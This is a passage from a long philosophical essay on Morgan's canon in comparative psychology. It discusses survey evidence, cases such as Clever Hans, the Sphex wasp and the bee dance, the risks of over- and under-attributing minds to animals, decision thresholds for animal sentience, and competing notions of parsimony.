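Philosophers have mostly inferred psychologists' beliefs from their publications. Fitzpatrick, for instance, suspects that many who state the conservative canon mean the restraining one. Marta Halina, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, points out in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that critics of the canon rely on claims about psychologists' beliefs and practices, which few people have studied systematically.

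In January 2021, Farrar and colleagues invited researchers who had recently published in six journals of animal cognition and comparative psychology to complete a survey. Of the 969 people they reached, 210 (about 22%) completed it. For one question, they showed respondents Morgan's 1903 wording of the canon, without the clause that allows higher explanations where there is independent evidence, and asked whether the canon was important to use when interpreting results.

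Over 70% agreed somewhat or strongly. That is more support than one might expect from Karin-D'Arcy's defence of the canon, *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology* (2005), in which she wrote that many modern comparative psychologists thought Morgan's constraints obsolete. She may still have been right, since opinions could have changed in sixteen years, and "many" can describe a minority.

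The figure doesn't show which version of the canon respondents were endorsing, since someone who takes it as a ban and someone who takes it as a reminder could both have ticked "strongly agree". *The hidden side of animal cognition research* reports that many of those who left written comments recognised that the canon is ambiguous, and many warned against applying it blindly. Most of those who defended it were really defending a principle they associated with it, such as parsimony, or an argument from the evolutionary relationships between species.

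Farrar then joined Voudouris, Cheke and Halina to survey over 200 comparative psychologists about the canon, the role of parsimony in interpreting animal behaviour, and the distinction between associative and cognitive processes. *Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today* (2025) reports the results. In their earlier article, Voudouris, Cheke and Halina cited a 2023 manuscript by the same four people, with nearly the same title, that had 319 participants. The manuscript was probably an earlier report of the same survey, and the two figures may count different groups.

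In a 2026 summary of the field, Halina cites the survey for her claim that most people now treat the canon as a principle of parsimony. On this reading "lower" means something like "simpler", though she adds that people disagree about what makes an explanation simpler. Psychologists who favour parsimony can also follow different versions of the canon. Van Rooijen, writing in 2010 about how animals respond to pointing, said that we should "prefer the simplest explanation", which is the conservative canon. Dwyer and Burgess also appealed to simpler mechanisms, but only as a reason not to accept the higher explanation.

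The survey differs from the published literature on one point, since according to Halina, scientists don't appear to think that the canon draws a line between associative and cognitive processes. In the literature, Crystal and Foote cited the canon to favour association over metacognition. Mercado (2016), in a commentary on the philosopher Starzak's *Interpretations without justification*, says that psychologists usually use the canon against explanations that may exaggerate what animals can do, and that the dispute is often between associative learning and something "more sophisticated". Beckers, De Houwer and Dwyer (2016), in *Reasoning Versus Association in Animal Cognition*, say that whether association can fully explain animal behaviour is one of the most intensely debated questions in the field.

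These observations are compatible with the survey, because a psychologist can apply the canon to a dispute about association without thinking that "lower" means "associative". She might apply it just as readily to two cognitive explanations, for example that an animal remembers where its food is, or that it relives the moment when it hid the food. Voudouris (2025), in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, goes further and argues that the apparent division between associative and cognitive explanations is an artefact of how psychologists generate hypotheses. The survey result is consistent with his view.

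Judging by the comments Farrar and colleagues collected, many psychologists already share some of philosophers' doubts about the canon. They also seem less attached to a strict rule than the quotations in Fitzpatrick's article suggest. Mercado, however, thought some comparative psychologists might be surprised to learn that philosophers had rejected the canon as a basis for choosing between explanations.

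*Morgan's ghosts* (2025), a commentary published in the same issue of the *Journal of Comparative Psychology* as the 2025 survey, concludes that the canon still matters to researchers, who now apply it less rigidly than earlier psychologists did. The comparison with earlier psychologists is harder to support. *Morgan's ghosts* describes the survey as a first empirical insight into what the canon means to scientists who use it, so there is no similar survey of an earlier generation. Textbooks like Griffith's are some evidence of how psychologists used to think, but textbook writers may have been more dogmatic than their colleagues in the laboratory.

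### Answers and practice

Both surveys rely on self-report, and the 2021 results give some reason to be wary of it. Respondents worried more about bias in the field than in their own work. They rarely admitted to questionable research practices, such as running many analyses and reporting only the significant ones, yet 52.7% thought other researchers sometimes did such things, and 27.9% thought they often did. If they were right about their colleagues, some of them were probably mistaken about themselves, or less than candid. Similarly, a psychologist may sincerely say that she uses the canon flexibly and still dismiss a higher explanation without considering it when she reviews someone else's paper.

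People who answer surveys may also differ from people who don't. If 70% of the respondents in 2021 supported the canon and the researchers who never replied were evenly split, support among everyone Farrar and colleagues contacted would have been about 54%.

Published papers would be better evidence of practice. Someone could collect experiments that could not exclude a lower explanation, then count how often the researchers concluded that the animal lacked the higher capacity and how often they left the question open. Fitzpatrick's quotations are a start, but he chose them to illustrate the different versions of the canon, so they don't show how common each version is.

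## Does the canon protect against anthropomorphic error?

Defenders of the canon seldom appeal to Morgan's evolutionary argument now. They are more likely to say that people see too much mind in animals, and that psychologists need a rule to hold them back. Their argument has three premises:

1. People tend to credit animals with more sophisticated minds than the animals have.
2. When researchers make this mistake, it leads their work astray.
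3. A default towards the lower explanation corrects the tendency.

If all three are true, psychologists have a reason to follow the canon even if lower explanations are no simpler than higher ones. There is good evidence that people over-attribute minds. It is much harder to show that defaulting to the lower explanation makes psychologists' conclusions more accurate, because this default can also lead them to miss capacities that animals have.

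### Clever Hans

The standard example of over-attribution is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him and sincerely believed in his abilities.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested whether Hans was calculating or reading signals from his questioners. The Hinternet's *Horse Sense* describes how he varied whether Hans could see the questioner and whether the questioner knew the answer. Neither should matter much to a horse that can add, but both strongly affected Hans's accuracy. According to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, Hans was right 89% of the time when von Osten knew the answer and was in view, but only 6% of the time without the cue.

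Pfungst also found the cue. After asking a question, the examiner stooped very slightly without realising it, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the examiner straightened up and Hans stopped (Center for Inquiry, 2013). In December 1904 a scientific commission announced that Hans could not reason and that von Osten had trained him unintentionally. The next year von Osten contacted Karl Krall, a wealthy jeweller who rejected Pfungst's explanation and eventually inherited the horse.

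Hans shows how badly sincere people can over-attribute, but his case is weak support for the canon. Pfungst ran a test that could have supported either explanation, rather than simply preferring the lower one. Someone who had only followed the canon would have been right to doubt the arithmetic, but wouldn't have discovered that Hans was noticing movements so small that the people making them were unaware of them. That is an impressive ability, so von Osten had underestimated his horse's eyesight as well as overestimating its mathematics.

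### The case for a counterweight

One horse doesn't establish a general tendency, but Karin-D'Arcy's *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology* offers a reason to expect one. People automatically interpret behaviour in terms of intentions, much as they see bands of colour in a continuous spectrum of light. We react differently to a slap depending on whether we take it as malice, a joke or an accident, and we rarely notice that we have interpreted anything. In her view, this habit evolved because it helped our ancestors predict other people. It could do that without revealing the true causes of human behaviour, let alone the causes of behaviour in other species. Steward, who rejects the canon, agrees that people have this bias, and cites the gods, demons and goblins they have invented to explain events.

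Karin-D'Arcy also draws on Daniel Povinelli's "reinterpretation hypothesis". Povinelli and his colleagues suppose that the common ancestors of humans and apes could already predict one another by picking up regularities in behaviour. Humans later evolved a second system for interpreting the same regularities as signs of what others want or intend, but the older system still produces much of our social behaviour. If so, similar behaviour would be weak evidence of similar thoughts, because a human and a chimpanzee could behave alike by using the older system they share, even though only the human thinks about other minds.

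Karin-D'Arcy applies this to experiments on whether chimpanzees understand seeing. In one series, a chimpanzee could beg for food from either of two people. In the critical test, one sat with his back to the chimpanzee but looked over his shoulder with his eyes open, while the other faced forward with his eyes closed. The chimpanzees preferred to beg from the one facing forward, who couldn't see them. She takes this to suggest that they were following a rule about which way a person's body faces.

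Another experiment is harder to interpret. A low-ranking chimpanzee faces a dominant rival across a room containing two pieces of food, and a barrier hides one piece from the rival. If she goes for the hidden piece, she may know what her rival can see. She may instead have learned to avoid food that a rival has turned towards, or she may just prefer to feed at the edges when a dominant animal is around. Karin-D'Arcy concludes that the experiment can't settle whether chimpanzees attribute mental states, and that in 2005 nobody could say either way.

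These verdicts are sensible, but one can reach them without the canon. The first experiment favours a rule about bodies because the chimpanzees failed a test they should have passed if they understood seeing. The second favours neither explanation if both predict the same choice.

Defenders also value the canon for the experiments it encourages. Zentall (2018), in *Morgan's Canon: Is it still a useful rule of thumb?*, discusses several cases in which researchers claimed to have found complex, human-like processes but simpler mechanisms may be sufficient. He says the point is to challenge investigators to devise procedures that can distinguish between the explanations, not to reduce behaviour to its lowest common denominator. He expects the results to be informative whichever explanation they support. Karin-D'Arcy likewise insists that the canon only stops researchers from jumping to conclusions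 and doesn't limit what they may observe or ask. She thinks this restraint is particularly important in a field with small samples, few replications and an eager popular press.

This is the best case for the canon, and many psychologists have probably designed better experiments because a reviewer invoked it. But it supports testing any explanation against alternatives, and gives no reason to test higher explanations more strictly than lower ones unless researchers err mostly in one direction.

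Even for ordinary people, the evidence of a uniform bias towards seeing minds is mixed. Buckner's *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* cites a meta-analysis by Malle, Knobe and Nelson of dozens of studies on how people explain behaviour. People were more likely to explain their own actions by beliefs and desires, and other people's by such things as personality and cultural background. If we think of animals as "others", this tendency would lead us to see too little thought in them. This is only suggestive, because none of the studies involved explaining animal behaviour.

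### The Sphex story

Scientists and philosophers have certainly erred in the other direction. A good example is a story about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it on the threshold while she goes inside, apparently to check the burrow, before coming out and pulling the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and goes in to check again. In the familiar version she never learns, and she repeated the whole routine each of the forty times someone moved the cricket.

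Wooldridge, an aerospace engineer turned science writer, told the story this way in 1963. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used it repeatedly over thirty years, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is really mechanical. Other writers then presented the story as a fact about these wasps in general, or even as a sign of how rigid insects are.

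Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published his observations in 1879. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and the other wasps he tried in that colony were just as stubborn. But he then tried a second colony some distance away. After two or three trials, a wasp there seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in, and her neighbours learned to do the same, some sooner than others. The next day, in a third place, moving the cricket fooled the wasps every time.

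The Peckhams, two other students of insect behaviour, later repeated the experiment with an American *Sphex*, which also began to pull her prey straight in after they had moved it several times. Wooldridge probably knew this, because *The Science of Life* by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which seems to have been his source, reports the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. He left it out, along with Fabre's name, so his readers had little chance of checking the story. Keijzer found studies of the behaviour up to 1985, and the results were never as clear as the story suggests. Many digger wasps skip the inspection after a few trials, and sometimes there are practical reasons for repeating it.

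This evidence refutes the claim that the wasp's routine never varies, but it doesn't show that she understands what she is doing. She might stop inspecting the burrow because the response wears off with repetition, and the differences between Fabre's colonies might be inherited. Still, people who would have laughed at Mrs Hutton's ants accepted for decades an anecdote that made a wasp look stupid, though they had no more evidence than Romanes's readers did.

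Keijzer offers two explanations for the popularity of the Sphex story. First, it is useful both to people who think human and insect minds are deeply different and to people who deny this, who can use it to ask whether humans are sphexish too. Second, it triggers our automatic habit of sorting things into agents and non-agents. Karin-D'Arcy blames a similar habit for over-attribution. If Keijzer is right, the habit can also cause the opposite error, because we may be too quick to treat a creature as a machine once it stops looking like an agent.

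The canon didn't create the Sphex story, but it wouldn't have stopped it, because a psychologist guarding only against higher explanations would have had no reason to look up Fabre.

### Bees and infant rats

Critics of the canon often cite von Frisch's discovery of the honeybee dance. A forager returning to the hive runs in a figure of eight, waggling her body along the central line. Steward describes what the other bees can learn from this dance. The angle between the central run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, so a run 40 degrees to the right of vertical means food 40 degrees to the right of the sun. A longer run means the food is further away, and a more vigorous dance means better food.

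For years after von Frisch published, sceptics maintained that the bees found food by smell. Steward shares Fitzpatrick's suspicion that von Frisch would have missed the meaning of the bees' dance if he had started from that explanation. Fitzpatrick uses the term "scaling up strategy" for always starting with the least sophisticated explanation that fits.

The case is persuasive about research strategy, with two reservations. First, people remember von Frisch because he was right. Judging whether bold hypotheses generally succeed would also require counting the researchers, such as Krall, who spent years on ones that came to nothing. Second, it is unclear whether the dance is a higher process on Morgan's scale. Bees might dance and follow dances by instinct, and Steward herself remarks that the processes behind an instinct can be staggeringly complex. So the sceptics, who certainly underestimated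 how much bees communicate, may not have underestimated how much bees think.

Steward's other example is about feeling. Infant rats make ultrasonic calls when taken out of the nest, and some researchers had interpreted these as cries of distress. Mark Blumberg and his colleagues proposed that the sound is a by-product of the pup compressing its abdomen to push blood back to its heart. Extreme cold and a drug called clonidine both slow a pup's heart, and both reliably produce the calls. In the team's experiments, clonidine both increased the return of blood to the heart and produced the calls. They concluded that the results strongly and directly supported their hypothesis and showed the pitfalls of anthropomorphic interpretation.

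Steward objects that the experiments give us no reason to think the distress hypothesis false. They do fall well short of refuting it, though she may underrate them. Blumberg's hypothesis predicted the clonidine result and the distress hypothesis didn't, so the result is some evidence for a common physical cause. But it is only indirect evidence about the disputed calls, which pups make when separated from the nest. The two hypotheses are also compatible, since a pup could be distressed and compress its abdomen, just as a sobbing child is both upset and short of breath.

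If psychologists assume that animals lack a capacity because nobody has proved that they have it, others may build theories of human nature on that mistake. In *Morgan's canon is not evidence*, Samuel and Clayton (2018) make this complaint about a theory of what episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, does for human communication. They say the theory relies heavily on the case against episodic memory in animals, and they question whether the canon is a suitable foundation for theories about supposedly human traits.

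### Measuring animals against an idealised human

Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to recognise human-like traits in animals that have them. Karin-D'Arcy reports that he accuses scientists of a double standard because they credit people with intentions and self-awareness in virtually all their social behaviour, but refuse to credit other primates with the same on similar evidence.

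Buckner thinks that the human half of this comparison is often wrong. He coined the word "anthropofabulation" for a combination of two mistakes. One is to define a mental capacity so that only human-level performance counts. The other is to exaggerate how well humans usually perform. An animal then has to match a standard that most people don't meet most of the time.

Buckner's main example is mindreading. Povinelli and other sceptics hold that genuine mindreading requires an animal to represent others' mental states abstractly and to reason about them across very different situations. Chimpanzees respond appropriately to what others can see when competing for food but mostly fail to when cooperating, so they don't qualify on this definition. Yet Povinelli has conceded that people don't rely on this ability in most of their everyday social dealings, and even that adults handle social situations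 in more chimp-like ways than young children do. Buckner finds something similar in debates about memory. Sceptics require an animal to replay past experiences consciously, but human memory is largely reconstruction, and people can have a vivid sense of remembering events that never happened.

Like the definitions, the tests can be unfair. Buckner cites Boesch's review of experiments comparing apes with humans. In many of them, captive chimpanzees had to deal with an experimenter of another species and unfamiliar materials, while the human subjects had lived freely, worked with other humans and sometimes had a parent nearby. If the chimpanzees do worse, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to their minds.

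To correct the bias, Buckner borrows a rule from David Hume, who wrote that any hypothesis about a mental operation common to people and animals must apply to both. In practice, this means choosing criteria that are fair to people and animals and being equally sceptical about both. If we won't take a monkey's choices as evidence that it feels unsure, we shouldn't automatically believe people who say they made a choice because they felt unsure.

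A defender of the canon can accept this. In one experiment, humans and two rhesus monkeys had to judge whether displays were dense or sparse, and could use an escape response to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer. Both species used it in the same pattern, and the humans said afterwards that they had been uncertain. Karin-D'Arcy suggests that both may have been using the same associative process, which only the humans described to themselves as uncertainty. This avoids the double standard by crediting the humans with less, and anyone who applies the canon this evenly will have to doubt many human achievements that psychologists usually take for granted.

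Buckner's argument identifies a bias that the canon can't correct. Under the canon, we ask whether an animal's behaviour requires a higher process. If we have exaggerated what that process involves, hardly any behaviour will seem to require it. The argument doesn't show that any animal reads minds, and there is nothing wrong with studying what only humans can do.

### Correcting one bias with another

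If over-attribution really is the more common mistake, defaulting to the lower explanation might improve accuracy on average, just as someone whose watch is ten minutes fast does well to subtract ten minutes. Whether the default helps depends on the size of the correction.

Suppose we could score how sophisticated an animal's mind is, and that people overestimate the score by an amount *b*. If they subtract a fixed correction *c*, their remaining error is *b* − *c*. The correction reduces the size of the error only if *c* is more than 0 and less than 2*b*. For example, if people overestimate by 10 points, subtracting 15 leaves them only 5 points too low. Subtracting 20 leaves them 10 points too low, as far off as before, and subtracting 25 leaves them 15 points too low.

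So a correction can overshoot by quite a lot and still help. But nobody knows *b*, and it probably varies between animals. Suppose people overrate dogs by 20 points and underrate wasps by 10. If they take 15 points off both ratings, their error about dogs falls to 5 and their error about wasps rises to 25. The average size of the error stays at 15 points.

The canon is also a much cruder correction than subtracting a fixed amount. A psychologist who follows it moves from the higher explanation to the lowest one that fits the data. The size of that move depends on which alternatives someone has thought of, not on how much people tend to exaggerate. In the scrub jay example, the move might be from mindreading to association or all the way to stress. If researchers managed to measure their bias for some species, they could correct for it directly and wouldn't need the canon.

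Steward adds that a bias is particularly dangerous once a whole discipline has adopted it. Colleagues can argue with an individual who over-attributes, but when the whole discipline shares a bias, researchers are less likely to run the experiments that might expose it, and their colleagues are less likely to believe the results. She quotes Franklin McMillan, who wrote in 2008 that it was "still politically wise to present oneself as soundly behaviorist".

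### Evidentialism and the loving ants

Under evidentialism, Fitzpatrick's alternative to the canon, higher and lower explanations must meet the same standard. For Fitzpatrick, evidence can include the animal's brain, its way of life and what we know about related species, as well as its behaviour.

Karin-D'Arcy had written that the canon pressures comparative psychologists to produce better science. Fitzpatrick asks why anyone should want to pressure them in only one direction. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed, with little direct evidence, that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour, so they needed to investigate further too.

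The main worry about evidentialism is that it may be too permissive. One can always invent a higher explanation, just as a critic can always invent a lower one. Steward tests this worry with an example about ants. When an attack threatens a nest, soldiers fight and workers carry the larvae to safety. Biologists have studied in detail how chemical signals called pheromones trigger these responses. But suppose someone says that the ants do this because they love their colony. If love predicts the same behaviour, an evidentialist might have to remain neutral between the two explanations.

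Steward says no, because we can ask what else would be true of a creature that loved something. We might expect it to be distressed when the loved thing was destroyed, to comfort and touch it, and to protect it more flexibly than ants can. We might also look for the kind of nervous system that emotion seems to depend on. She thinks considerations like these will nearly always favour one hypothesis. If they didn't, she would remain agnostic about whether ants feel emotions.

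This is a good answer, though it relies heavily on background knowledge. Her signs of love are also rather mammalian. An insect that loved its colony in some other way might not comfort anyone, and Buckner would ask whether we had defined love by looking at ourselves. That is a reason to be less confident in the conclusion about ants, but the two explanations still aren't equally well supported, because we know a good deal about how pheromones guide ants and have no independent sign of love.

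A defender of the canon could also object that people who can't see their own bias may need a rule that works even when they feel sure. Von Osten believed he had excellent evidence, so telling him to endorse only what the evidence favoured would have changed nothing.

Good intentions aren't enough, as the objection says, but it would have helped von Osten to have someone who didn't know the answers ask the questions. Precautions like this work against bias in either direction. If the people scoring a video don't know which hypothesis it is meant to test, they can't favour the higher or the lower one. Elliott Sober, whom Fitzpatrick quotes, says that the only "prophylactic" we need against these errors is empiricism. That is true if empiricism includes blind tests and fair controls, but too optimistic if it only means trying to be objective.

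The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science allows that the canon may be useful in particular contexts even if it has no justification as a universal principle. For instance, a research group that has repeatedly mistaken responses to cues for understanding has good reason to check for cues first. Welsh, in *Of Parrots and Parsimony*, also considers the canon a useful guideline, but thinks people may have applied it too enthusiastically to species they already had relevant knowledge about.

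### Which hypothesis should be the null?

Even researchers who accept evidentialism can reintroduce the canon through their choice of null hypothesis. In many statistical tests, researchers begin with a null hypothesis, often that there is no effect or difference, and reject it only if the data would be very surprising were it true. If their null hypothesis is that an animal lacks a capacity, they can end up assuming the capacity is absent until someone proves otherwise, as they would under the canon.

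Some researchers choose a different null hypothesis. Karin-D'Arcy quotes Parker and McKinney's remark that in scientific studies "anthropomorphism is the null hypothesis", meaning that researchers begin by assuming that apes are like us. Menzel and Johnson went further and suggested that the opposite of the canon may be appropriate for closely related species. On their suggestion, we should assume that others are as intelligent and complicated in their own way as we are in ours, until someone proves otherwise.

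Karin-D'Arcy objects that this makes anthropomorphic explanations too easy to accept. Experiments on apes use few animals and are rarely repeated, so they will often fail to disprove whatever researchers assumed at the start. She would instead begin with traits common to a wider group, such as primates or mammals, and treat human abilities as possible specialisations.

Her point about small experiments is correct, but it applies just as much to her own null. Suppose chimpanzees have some capacity, and an experiment with six of them has a 30% chance of detecting it. If the null is that they lack the capacity, the experiment will fail to reject it 70% of the time, although it is false. Three independent experiments of this kind would all miss the capacity about 34% of the time. Researchers who then concluded that chimpanzees lack it would be mistaking the weakness of their tests for evidence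 of absence. If the null were instead that chimpanzees have the capacity, equally weak experiments could lead researchers to credit them with one they lack.

Failing to reject a null hypothesis doesn't show that it is true. Researchers can choose whichever null suits their statistics, as long as they don't treat it as what everyone should believe until it is rejected. It is usually more informative to state what each explanation predicts and to report how strongly the data favour one over the other. Fitzpatrick cites Andrews and Huss's 2014 article on the null hypothesis, along with de Waal and Sober, for the point that if over-attribution is an error that needs correcting, so is under-attribution.

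### When one error is worse than the other

The two errors may not be equally bad, which can justify treating them differently. This difference affects what we should do, which is easy to confuse with what we should believe.

Buckner gives the example of a low-ranking animal judging whether a dominant one is angry. If it misses the signs it may be killed, but if it runs away needlessly it loses very little, so it does well to flee at slight and unreliable signs of anger. An observer might conclude that it is bad at recognising anger, even though it is responding sensibly to unequal risks.

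The same reasoning applies to people deciding how to treat an animal. Let *p* be the probability that the animal has some trait. Let *O* be the cost of over-attribution, which we pay if we treat the trait as present and it is absent. Let *U* be the cost of under-attribution, which we pay if we treat it as absent and it is present. Treating it as present has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *O*, and treating it as absent has an expected cost of *p* × *U*. The first is lower whenever

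*p* > *O* / (*O* + *U*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and we should act on whichever hypothesis is more probable. If under-attribution is four times worse, the threshold falls to 1/5, or 0.2. With *O* set at 1 and *U* at 4, the expected costs are:

| Probability that the trait is present | Cost of treating it as present | Cost of treating it as absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
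| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

At a probability of 0.3, we should treat the trait as present while still believing that it is probably absent. This also helps explain why von Frisch could reasonably pursue an idea he couldn't yet support. An improbable hypothesis can be worth investigating if missing it would be a great loss.

The calculation matters most for sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain, because many people think that an animal's suffering matters morally. Suppose the probability that crabs feel pain is 0.3, and a proposed rule would require fishmongers to stun them before boiling them. If stunning a crab that feels nothing does 1 unit of harm and boiling a sentient crab alive does 19, the threshold is 0.05, so the rule is justified. A complete ban on catching crabs might do 60 units of harm if crabs feel nothing, while not having the ban might do 20 if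 they feel pain. The threshold would then be 0.75, so the ban isn't justified. The probability of sentience needed to justify protecting an animal therefore depends on the protection proposed.

A fair objection is that this reasoning might justify protecting almost anything. If ignoring suffering is 999 times worse than protecting a creature needlessly, the threshold is 0.001, and we could hardly be sure that ants fall below it. Part of the answer is that *O* should include the harm needless protection does to other animals. Money spent on ants can't be spent on pigs, which are much more likely to suffer. But the numbers are still largely guesses, and people with a stake in the result will be tempted to choose convenient ones. Steward points out that if animals are complicated automata, we needn't worry so much about farming, experiments or the destruction of habitats. She warns that a seemingly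 sober rule of method may just enshrine the prejudices that are most useful to us.

Morgan thought that an ungenerous view of animals has no practical consequences comparable to those of an ungenerous view of a neighbour. If under-attribution did no harm, *U* would be 0 and the threshold would be 1, so we should never treat an animal as having a trait unless we were certain of it. Anyone who thinks that animals can be wronged has to set *U* above 0, and then we can have a duty to protect animals even if we are somewhat uncertain about their minds.

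## In what senses can one explanation be simpler than another?

Psychologists who treat the canon as a principle of parsimony can argue that the lower explanation is simpler, and that scientists in every field prefer simpler explanations, without having to show that people over-attribute minds. But in 1954 E. Newbury pointed out in the *Psychological Bulletin* that parsimony means getting by with fewer of something, and "lower" doesn't mean "fewer". Steward thinks Newbury was the first to say so. Sober quoted the point approvingly in 1998, though Thomas reports that most people seem to have overlooked Newbury's article.

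A lower explanation might still involve fewer of something, but anyone who says so has to say what she is counting, and there are many candidates. Epstein (1984), in *The Principle of Parsimony and Some Applications in Psychology*, combined several of them. He wrote that if two theories account for the same facts, we should prefer the one that is briefer, makes assumptions we can easily give up, refers to observables and is as general as possible. He thought psychologists often violated this principle by attributing complex behaviour to cognitive processes. But his definition gives no way to choose between a brief, general theory that refers to unobservable things and a long, narrow one that refers only to observables.

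### What we might count

Suppose a chimpanzee uses sticks to pull in food from outside her enclosure. Her keepers vary how far away the food is and give her sticks of different lengths and stiffness, and she nearly always picks one that will work. The higher explanation is that she understands that a stick must reach the food and be stiff enough to move it. The lower explanation is that she has learned by association which sticks bring in food at which distances. Suppose we also know that people who do this task understand how the stick works.

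| What we count | Which explanation is simpler? |
|---|---|
| Processes | Depends on whether twenty learned links are one process or twenty |
| Kinds of process | Association if we consider only the chimpanzee, but a tie if we include humans |
| Assumptions about her past | Understanding |
| Explanations for the two species | Understanding |
| Computation | Depends on how many situations she has to deal with |
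| Evolutionary changes | Understanding or a tie, depending on other species |

Four distances and five types of stick make twenty combinations. If the chimpanzee learned about each one separately, the lower explanation involves twenty links and the higher one a single piece of understanding. But a psychologist could also count all associative learning as one process. The higher explanation would then involve two, if we accept the assumption Clatterbuck and Sober find in Morgan that an animal with a higher faculty must also have a lower one.

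This assumption provides the best argument that "lower" does mean "fewer", since an animal that can reason would always have one more faculty than an otherwise similar animal that can't. But that comparison covers everything in the animal's mind. If we only ask what made her choose this stick, each explanation involves one process.

If we count kinds of process, the lower explanation is usually simpler, because chimpanzees certainly learn by association and understanding would be something extra. But the count depends on whose minds we are explaining. Humans have both kinds of process, so a psychologist explaining both species needs both kinds whatever she says about the chimpanzee. Attributing understanding to the chimpanzee then adds no new kind of process, just as diagnosing a second case of measles adds no new disease.

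Fitzpatrick points out that an associative explanation may require more assumptions about what an animal has already experienced. It has to assume, for example, that our chimpanzee has tried enough sticks at enough distances to learn which ones work. The higher explanation is simpler in this respect only if nobody knows her history. Morgan had watched Tony fumble at the gate for three weeks, so he didn't have to assume that the dog had had the chance to learn by trial and error.

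An explanation may also seem simpler if it accounts for similar behaviour in the same way wherever we find it. If people and chimpanzees both choose sticks by understanding them, we need only one explanation for both species. But an explanation can unify some things while separating others, as in the dispute over the calls of infant rats. According to Steward, Blumberg and Sokoloff called their theory more parsimonious because the same bodily event would explain the calls in every situation. Steward replies that we already know some infant animals cry out because they are distressed, so the distress hypothesis is parsimonious too. Blumberg and Sokoloff's theory would unify the situations in which rat pups call, whereas the distress hypothesis would unify rat pups with other infants. I don't see how we could decide which kind of unity matters more without knowing more about rats.

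### Noughts and crosses

In a 1999 review for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought people mistake the canon for a rule of simplicity because they assume two things. The first is that a higher faculty is one that can do more powerful computations. For example, solving problems by rules seems higher than solving them by rote, because rules can solve every problem that rote memory can, and some others. The second is that a theory is simpler if it attributes behaviour to a lower faculty.

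Fodor's counterexample to the second assumption is noughts and crosses. A player who memorised all 255,168 possible games, counting each sequence of moves as a different game, would never lose. But a player can also avoid losing by following about eight rules, starting with "complete a line if you can" and "otherwise block your opponent's line". Fodor says that rules like these take less computation and less memory than playing by rote. So if a friend plays well, a preference for simple theories need not lead us to think that she has memorised the games.

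The example shows that a lower process can be more demanding than a higher one. It is a weaker objection to the canon as Morgan stated it. We have plenty of independent evidence that people can follow rules, so Morgan would have allowed us to explain our friend's play that way.

How hard it is to play from memory also depends on what the player memorises. Only 5,478 positions can arise in the game, so she could learn a good reply to each instead of learning whole games. That is still far too much for most people, but a computer can store it easily. A computer might even need fewer steps to look up a reply than to work through eight rules, although it would use more memory. Rules are therefore the better guess for a friend, while a stored table is a reasonable guess for a program. Both judgements depend on what we know about the player, so we can't make either just by deciding whether rote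 or rules are simpler in general.

The same goes for the chimpanzee. If she only ever faces two sticks and one distance, remembering which stick works may take less computation than understanding why it works. With hundreds of combinations of stick and distance, understanding may take less, unless she can treat similar sticks alike and so needs only a few memories.

Fodor also argued that a powerful faculty needn't have complicated machinery. A Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, can perform any computation that any other computer can. Yet the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed out that one could build it from two kinds of pebble and an endless roll of toilet paper. This is a good argument against assuming that a more powerful faculty must be more complex. But the machine also needs instructions to do anything useful, and the instructions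 for understanding sticks might be very long.

Fodor concluded that we have no reason to prefer higher or lower explanations before we look at the evidence. To illustrate this, he swapped "higher" and "lower" in Morgan's canon and called the result "Fodor's Pop Gun". He wondered why people sniggered only at his rule, since he considered the two equally silly.

### Counting evolutionary changes

Biologists also apply cladistic parsimony, the principle of preferring the evolutionary history that requires the fewest changes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham's razor* gives the example of birds. All living birds have wings, so cladists infer that their common ancestor had wings too. Otherwise wings would have had to evolve many times among its descendants.

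To apply this to minds, suppose that humans produce some behaviour by a higher mechanism, *M*. Chimpanzees show the same behaviour, and we want to know whether they use *M* or a lower mechanism, *L*. We also need an outgroup, a species more distantly related to humans and chimpanzees than they are to each other. The number of changes depends on what the outgroup does.

| Outgroup | Humans | Chimpanzees | Fewest changes |
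|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't show the behaviour | *M* | *M* | 1 |
| Doesn't show the behaviour | *M* | *L* | 2 |
| Shows it by *L* | *M* | *M* | 1 |
| Shows it by *L* | *M* | *L* | 1 |

If the outgroup doesn't show the behaviour, the simplest assumption is that the ancestor of all three species didn't either. *M* could then have evolved once, in the line leading to the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, and both species could have inherited it. If chimpanzees use *L* instead, at least two changes must have occurred. *M* and *L* could have evolved separately after the two lines split, or *L* could have evolved before the split and *M* could have replaced it later in the human line. In this case, counting changes favours the higher explanation.

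Suppose that the outgroup produces the behaviour by *L*, as did the common ancestor of all three species. If humans and chimpanzees both use *M*, it could have replaced *L* once, before their lines split. If only humans use *M*, it could have replaced *L* once, after the split. Both histories involve one change, so the number of changes favours neither hypothesis.

The count also depends on what we treat as a change. Associative learning is so widespread that chimpanzees would not have needed to evolve it to use sticks. Suppose the outgroup can learn by association, but never uses sticks because its hands are unsuitable. Humans and chimpanzees would both have needed better hands, whichever explanation is true. Apart from that, each explanation again needs only one change. On the lower explanation, *M* evolved in humans, and on the higher one, it evolved in the common ancestor of humans and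 chimpanzees.

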